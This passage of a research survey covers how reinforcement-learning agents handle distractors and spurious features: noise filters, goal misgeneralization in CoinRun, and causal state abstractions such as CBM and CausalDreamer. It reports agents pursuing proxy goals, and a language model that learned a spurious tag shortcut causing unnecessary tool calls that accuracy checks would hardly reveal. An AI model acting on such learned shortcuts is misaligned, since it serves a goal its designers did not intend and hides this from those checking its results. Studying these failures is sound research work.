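In the reaching task, by contrast, the ball appears at a random place and the arm can't move it, but the agent needs the ball's position to choose where to move the arm. An encoder that discarded this position would do badly. On their project page, Wang and colleagues report that the x branch contained the positions of both the arm and the ball, so Denoised MDP can keep an uncontrollable variable that matters.

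The ball's position, however, is easier to record than a light that matters only briefly, because the ball stays still for the whole episode and affects the reward at every step. Even so, Denoised MDP fell furthest behind Dreamer on the reaching task with a plain background, scoring 686 ± 216 against Dreamer's 876 ± 57 in Liu and colleagues' table. Some runs may have recorded the ball poorly, but neither paper investigated this.

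On the CARLA highway, the agent must react to other vehicles, and Denoised MDP scored well below Iso-Dream++. CARLA's reward has no obvious additive noise, so CARLA tests for the opposite error from RoboDesk. A single benchmark could test for both errors if the RoboDesk robot had to press the green button only while a lamp was on. The television would then be a distractor in the reward, and the lamp would determine the best action. An agent that filtered out nothing would have to cope with the video, while one that filtered out everything uncontrollable would press the button at the wrong times.

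Recent benchmarks mostly make the distractors harder to ignore without connecting them to the reward:

- Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MInCo*, compared their method with Dreamer, TIA, Denoised MDP, Iso-Dream and others on moving backgrounds. Their method replaces image reconstruction with a loss that compares shifted copies of the same image, and adds reward prediction and an inverse loss. It scored 957 on the walking task, compared with 588 for Dreamer. The backgrounds didn't affect the reward, so the test can't show whether reward prediction would draw them in.
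- *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) adds moving objects that look like the target, at nine levels of difficulty. The task itself stays the same, so the agent can still ignore every added object.
- Jha and colleagues tested *CausalDreamer* on tasks with changed backgrounds, objects and mazes. It scored 0.307 on a scale from random play (0) to expert play (1), compared with 0.246 for the model it started from. The unchanged tasks include the video game *Pong*, where the player must react to a ball and an opponent, but none of the models did clearly better there than random actions.

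### Separating the noise without deleting it

*CausalDreamer* plans with all four of its groups of variables, so it doesn't need to choose which to keep and which to delete. A noisy background patch would probably end up in the same uncontrollable, reward-relevant group as a traffic light. Group membership alone wouldn't distinguish the two, but both would remain available to the planner.

*Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) separates the scene without using the reward. Its model predicts the next state for every available action and averages the predictions. The average goes into a passive part, and each action's difference from the average goes into an action part. In the RoboDesk example, the predicted greenness in front of the desert is 0.5 or 0.2, depending on whether the robot presses the button, so the average is 0.35 and the differences are +0.15 and −0.15. In front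 of the forest, the average rises to 0.75 but the differences stay the same, so the video affects only the passive part.

A traffic light would also be in the passive part, since its colour is the same whether the car stops or goes. A planner can react to the light only if it reads the passive part as well as the action part. Li and colleagues tested the separation on Atari games, including *Freeway*, where the player crosses lanes of traffic, but they report better control only in a grid world. They also found that the method fails when a distractor's movement depends on the agent's actions.

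Methods that don't use the reward can't be misled by noise in it, but they can still leave a stoplight out of their representation. Byrd and colleagues, whose planner uses only the controllable part, concede that their method can't capture things that interfere directly with the task, such as an object blocking the view. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) uses an inverse loss to guide which regions of the image a world model reconstructs. That loss doesn't train the model to attend to a stoplight when the car's own motion already reveals the action.

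A filter could instead learn from the agent's choices. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, multiply each input variable by a learned weight between 0 and 1. They train the weights with the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss of either the *actor*, the network that chooses actions, or the *critic*, the network that estimates action values. To 12 control tasks they added 40 distractors, half of which responded to the agent's actions. Agents with the weights performed nearly as well as agents that received only the relevant variables.

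The actor's loss and the critic's loss worked about equally well, but none of the 40 distractors affected the reward. With noise in the reward, the two losses should produce different weights. The critic has to predict the 2 points that the shower takes off the reward, so its loss favours keeping the shower. The actor's loss depends on which action is better, and the shower doesn't change that, so weights trained on this loss could drop the shower and keep the stoplight. Dropping the shower would make the critic's estimates noisier, since both networks receive the same weighted inputs. Senapati and Hanna could test this by letting some of their distractors add to the reward.

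## Features that predict reward only in the training data

The shower at the junction is a distractor, but it does lower the reward. A filter that keeps whatever predicts reward can also keep *spurious* features, which predict reward in the training data without affecting the reward. The car's radio would be spurious if it happened to be on only when the roads were quiet.

### Bright roads and busy roads

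*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents eight simulated tasks built around correlations that hold only in the training data. In one, set in the CARLA driving simulator, the car trains in heavy traffic by day and on an empty road in the evening. Brightness doesn't cause traffic, but both depend on the time of day. The test reverses the pairing, with heavy traffic in the evening and an empty road by day.

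They scaled the returns so that Soft Actor-Critic, which filters nothing, scored 1 under the training conditions:

| Method | Training conditions | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic | 1.00 ± 0.09 | 0.56 ± 0.13 |
| The same, with random noise added to the states | 1.04 ± 0.09 | 0.55 ± 0.15 |
| DBC, the bisimulation method | 0.75 ± 0.12 | 0.52 ± 0.18 |
| Ding and colleagues' own method | 0.92 ± 0.31 | 0.99 ± 0.11 |

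The agent received 24 numbers rather than a camera image, so darkness can't have hidden the other vehicles. A policy that had learned to react to vehicles only in daylight would fail in this way. However, the score combines results from full evening roads and empty daytime roads, so it doesn't show which condition caused the failure.

In theory, bisimulation should ignore brightness, because two states that differ only in brightness bring the same rewards. But in the training data, brightness changed only when traffic did, so DBC's encoder had no examples showing that brightness alone makes no difference. A controllability-based abstraction would avoid this mistake, since the car doesn't control the daylight, but it would discard the traffic too.

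Some of the other tasks are less clear-cut. In one, another driver always accelerates during training but brakes to block the car during the test, and Soft Actor-Critic's score falls to 0.13. The other driver's behaviour matters for the car's decisions, so the drop may be partly due to a harder or less familiar opponent.

### A filter with room for one feature

A filter based on reward prediction can select the wrong feature. Suppose traffic is heavy or light with equal chance, and the car earns 1 point for choosing the suitable speed and 0 otherwise. A sensor measures the traffic directly but is right only 80% of the time. In the training data, brightness agrees with the traffic in 90% of cases, so the filter selects brightness over the sensor.

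Brightness provides 0.53 bits of information about the traffic and the sensor 0.28 bits. A filter allowed only one feature therefore picks brightness, which predicts the reward of each action better. These are the shares of cases in which the car then chooses the right speed:

| Feature | Training data | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Sensor reading | 80% | 80% | 80% |

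Collecting more data on the same roads doesn't help, because brightness really is the better predictor there.

Giving the representation room for both features doesn't change the car's choices if the features' errors are independent. Brightness is right and the sensor wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of training cases, while only the sensor is right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The best policy for the training data therefore follows brightness whenever the two disagree, and its accuracy still drops to 50% when the correlation disappears. But this failure is easier to repair than one where a frozen encoder has dropped the sensor reading, which practice can't restore. If the representation contains the reading, the policy can learn to use it with some practice under the new conditions.

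### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of this failure comes from the video game *CoinRun*. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but its behaviour serves a different goal.

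Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved right and jumped at random. The trained agent's better handling of monsters and lava could explain all of this small difference.

No filter had removed the coin from the agent's images. During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward, so the reward gave no reason to prefer either. Langosco and colleagues suggest that "move right" was easier for the network to learn. An encoder trained to predict reward could just as easily keep the end wall and drop the coin.

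The actor and the critic also learned different things. In 950 images, the critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. When the end wall was made permeable, the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall. The actor had learned to move in a direction, not to stop at the place the critic had learned to value. A filter trained on the actor's loss might therefore keep a different spurious feature from one trained on the critic's loss.

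### How many exceptions are enough

A few training levels that break the coincidence can make the failure much less common. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also reports that more varied training levels prevented the failure in *CoinRun*.

Later work found that 2% isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the top-left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. In a version where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

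The proof explains why rare exceptions may have no effect. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and exceptions make up a share α of the training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner gets the best possible return on all the other levels and loses at most 1 on each exception, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If α ≤ ε and training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible, training may stop at this policy.

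In the traffic example, the filter needs many more exceptions, for a different reason. If a share m of the training drives has no correlation between brightness and traffic, brightness is right in

0.9(1 − m) + 0.5m = 0.9 − 0.4m

of cases. This falls below the sensor's 80% only when m exceeds 25%. With a perfect sensor, any m above zero would make the sensor the better predictor. The coin resembles a perfect sensor, since touching it always brings the reward, which may be why so few exceptions helped there.

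To fix this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues choose training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so training repeats those levels more often. In the corner maze, every version of this method coped even when only 1% of levels were exceptions. But a method that only replays levels can't repeat one that never occurs. Regret is also hard to estimate. In a task with keys and chests, one version that used estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

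If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, the reward data can't show whether the goal is to collect the coin or to reach the end. Armstrong and colleagues had their program compare old and new levels and propose two possible reward functions, one for each goal, so that a person could pick the correct one. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels.

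### When a hidden cause drives both

Instead of ranking features by how well they predict reward, a filter can test whether each one adds anything to the others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a method called Causal Bisimulation Modeling, or CBM. It keeps variable j as a cause of the reward r if

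E[ log ( p(r | x) / p(r | x₋ⱼ) ) ] ≥ ε

where x contains all the state variables and the action, x₋ⱼ is the same list without variable j, and ε is a small threshold. CBM also keeps every variable that influences the selected ones. It was partly a response to an earlier method that would drop traffic lights because the car can't affect them.

If x contains the exact traffic, brightness adds no information and CBM correctly drops it. If x contains only the sensor that is right 80% of the time, brightness adds 0.36 bits of information about the traffic, and CBM keeps it as a cause of the reward if the threshold is low enough.

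Time of day can also cause the test in Liu and colleagues' IFactor to give a wrong result, even when the traffic reading is perfect. The test compares cases with the same *previous* values of the reward-relevant variables, not the same present values. Suppose the car has an exact measurement of how busy the road was a moment ago, but the model has no variable for the time of day. Roads empty as evening falls, so the present brightness helps predict how the traffic has changed since that measurement. Brightness therefore helps predict the return and passes the test.

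The assumption that fails is that the model includes every common cause of its variables. CBM assumes that, given the present state and action, each variable's next value is independent of the others'. Ding and colleagues' formal model drops this assumption by adding a hidden cause c that can affect several variables at once:

s′ᵢ ~ Pᵢ(· | s, a, c)

In the traffic example, c is the time of day. A causal graph without c shows no connection between the next values of brightness and traffic, but they are still dependent in the data. This violates the Markov assumption behind IFactor's test, though faithfulness can still hold. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) also uses the Markov and faithfulness assumptions to recover the causal links in its world model. IFactor could avoid the error by learning the time of day as a hidden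 variable, if the images and rewards reveal it.

Dropping an uncontrollable variable can hide a common cause of actions and their results. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of *Pong* in which an expert player sees the whole screen but the learning agent doesn't see the opponent. The opponent's position influences both the expert's moves and their results, so recordings of the expert's play can mislead the agent about what each move achieves. None of the standard agents tested learned to play well, and adding the expert's recordings made their learning worse. An encoder that discards the opponent as uncontrollable would create the same problem for a learner.

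An agent's own habits can create spurious features. If an agent always takes the same corridor to its goal, the corridor's red floor predicts reward, even though the reward would be the same if the floor were blue. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) shows that training on the *advantage*, an action's value relative to the value of the state, reduces this effect by giving less weight to the actions the agent already tends to choose.

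### Breaking the correlation

Ding and colleagues' method breaks the correlation by altering the training data. It takes a recorded state and replaces one variable with its value from another recorded state, chosen to differ as much as possible in that variable and as little as possible in the rest. This can pair daytime brightness with an empty road, for example. A learned model then predicts the next state and the reward, with a penalty that favours few causal links. Training on a mixture of real and altered data gave the score of 0.99 after the swap. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the replacements sometimes break real causal links too, and they tested the method only on short lists of state variables, not on images.

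An older approach compares several training environments and looks for features whose relation to the reward stays the same. Suppose brightness agrees with traffic in 95% of cases in one city and 75% in another, while the sensor is right 80% of the time in both. Brightness is the better predictor in the pooled data, at 85%, but only the sensor's accuracy is the same in both cities. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) proves that this approach can find the smallest set of causal variables if the environments differ in suitable ways, though a single environment may not be enough.

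A designer who already knows which variables are causal can remove the rest. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds eight features to the task of balancing a pole on a cart. These features reveal the best action during training but become noise during the test. The paper avoids them by giving the policy only the four original variables. This doesn't help a designer who has to find out which features are spurious.

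Similar failures occur in language models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes models that score chatbot answers partly by their length or style. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems. In one experiment, they put an irrelevant tag resembling a web-index label in front of every factual question. When they later put the tag in front of simpler mathematics problems, the rate of web searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so checking the final answers would hardly have revealed the problem.

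Tags that linked mathematics to a programming tool had little effect. The model hadn't improved much on the mathematics problems during training, and Yang and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts form only for tools a model has learned to use well. They removed the unnecessary searches by subtracting half a point for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary.

### Four groups in CausalDreamer

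*CausalDreamer* tries to separate relevant from irrelevant features within a large world model. Jha and colleagues start with a pretrained model of 350 million parameters and leave its image encoder unchanged. Four additional networks turn each encoded image into four groups of variables. In a driving scene, the groups should contain things like these:

| | Used to predict the reward | Not used to predict the reward |
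|---|---|---|
| Network receives the action | The car's own speed | Radio |
| Network does not receive the action | Crossing vehicle | Clouds |

If z₁ and z₂ are the two groups in the middle column, the predicted reward is

r̂ = h(z₁, z₂)

The researchers train the four networks and the reward predictor h to minimize the error in reconstructing the original encoding plus 0.1 times the error in the predicted reward. They then fine-tune the world model to predict all four groups, and a planner chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward.

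This design has a place for the crossing vehicle, but it can't distinguish a cause of the reward from a feature that is only correlated with it. If brightness helps predict the reward in the training data, putting brightness in the middle column lowers the loss.

Jha and colleagues also trained a *matched control*, which received the same amount of extra training on the same data but didn't use the four groups. In these planning scores, 0 is random play and 1 is expert play:

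| Tasks | Original model | Matched control | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 familiar tasks, average | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.199 |
| *Pong* (one of the 10) | −0.083 | −0.145 | 0.007 |
| *Bird-attack* (one of the 10) | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| 6 altered tasks, average | 0.246 | no score | 0.307 |
| 4 new environments, average | 0.028 | no score | −0.055 |

The control suggests that extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement on familiar tasks. But its average comes from only 10 of the 20 starting conditions used for the other models, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The altered tasks, where the improvement was larger, had no control, so the extra training could have contributed to the improvement there.

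*Pong* and presumably *bird-attack* require the player to react to things it doesn't control, so they should show whether the group for uncontrollable, reward-relevant variables is useful. All three models played both games about as badly as a random agent, or worse. Yet the change in *Pong* from slightly worse than random to random accounts for more than a third of CausalDreamer's average improvement on the ten familiar tasks.

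### What a changed background tests

Jha and colleagues tested the separation directly on two tasks, catching a ball in a cup and turning an object with a finger. They rendered the same sequence of states and actions with two different backgrounds, so the rewards were identical, and measured which variables changed. In CausalDreamer, 79% of the change in the cup task and 74% in the finger task occurred in the two groups of variables not used to predict the reward, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding half of the original encoding.

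The separation therefore keeps most of a harmless change in appearance out of the reward-relevant groups, although about a quarter still reached them. One possible reason is that the 200 training tasks aren't labelled for the reward predictor h, so a background that identifies the task may help it predict the reward.

The planning scores fit this result. CausalDreamer scored higher than the original model on both tasks with a new background (0.175 against 0.088 for the cup and 0.316 against 0.087 for the finger) and when a banana replaced the cube that a robot had to push (0.222 against 0.005). It scored lower on all three tasks with a new maze layout, which affected which way the agent had to go.

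Changing the background tests how the model handles something that is irrelevant both in training and afterwards, but not how it handles a background that predicts reward only in training. To test that, the researchers could make the background dark in training whenever the ball was easy to catch, then reverse the pairing afterwards, as Ding and colleagues did with daylight and traffic. During training, the reward loss would favour putting the darkness in the reward-relevant groups.

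A new background also doesn't test whether the model keeps an uncontrollable variable that matters. Changing the path of the ball in *Pong* would test this, because the change should appear in the group for uncontrollable, reward-relevant variables. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether reward-relevant content stays in the groups meant for it. Even perfect separation might not protect the planner, because the fine-tuned world model predicts rewards from all four groups, including the two meant for variables that don't affect reward.
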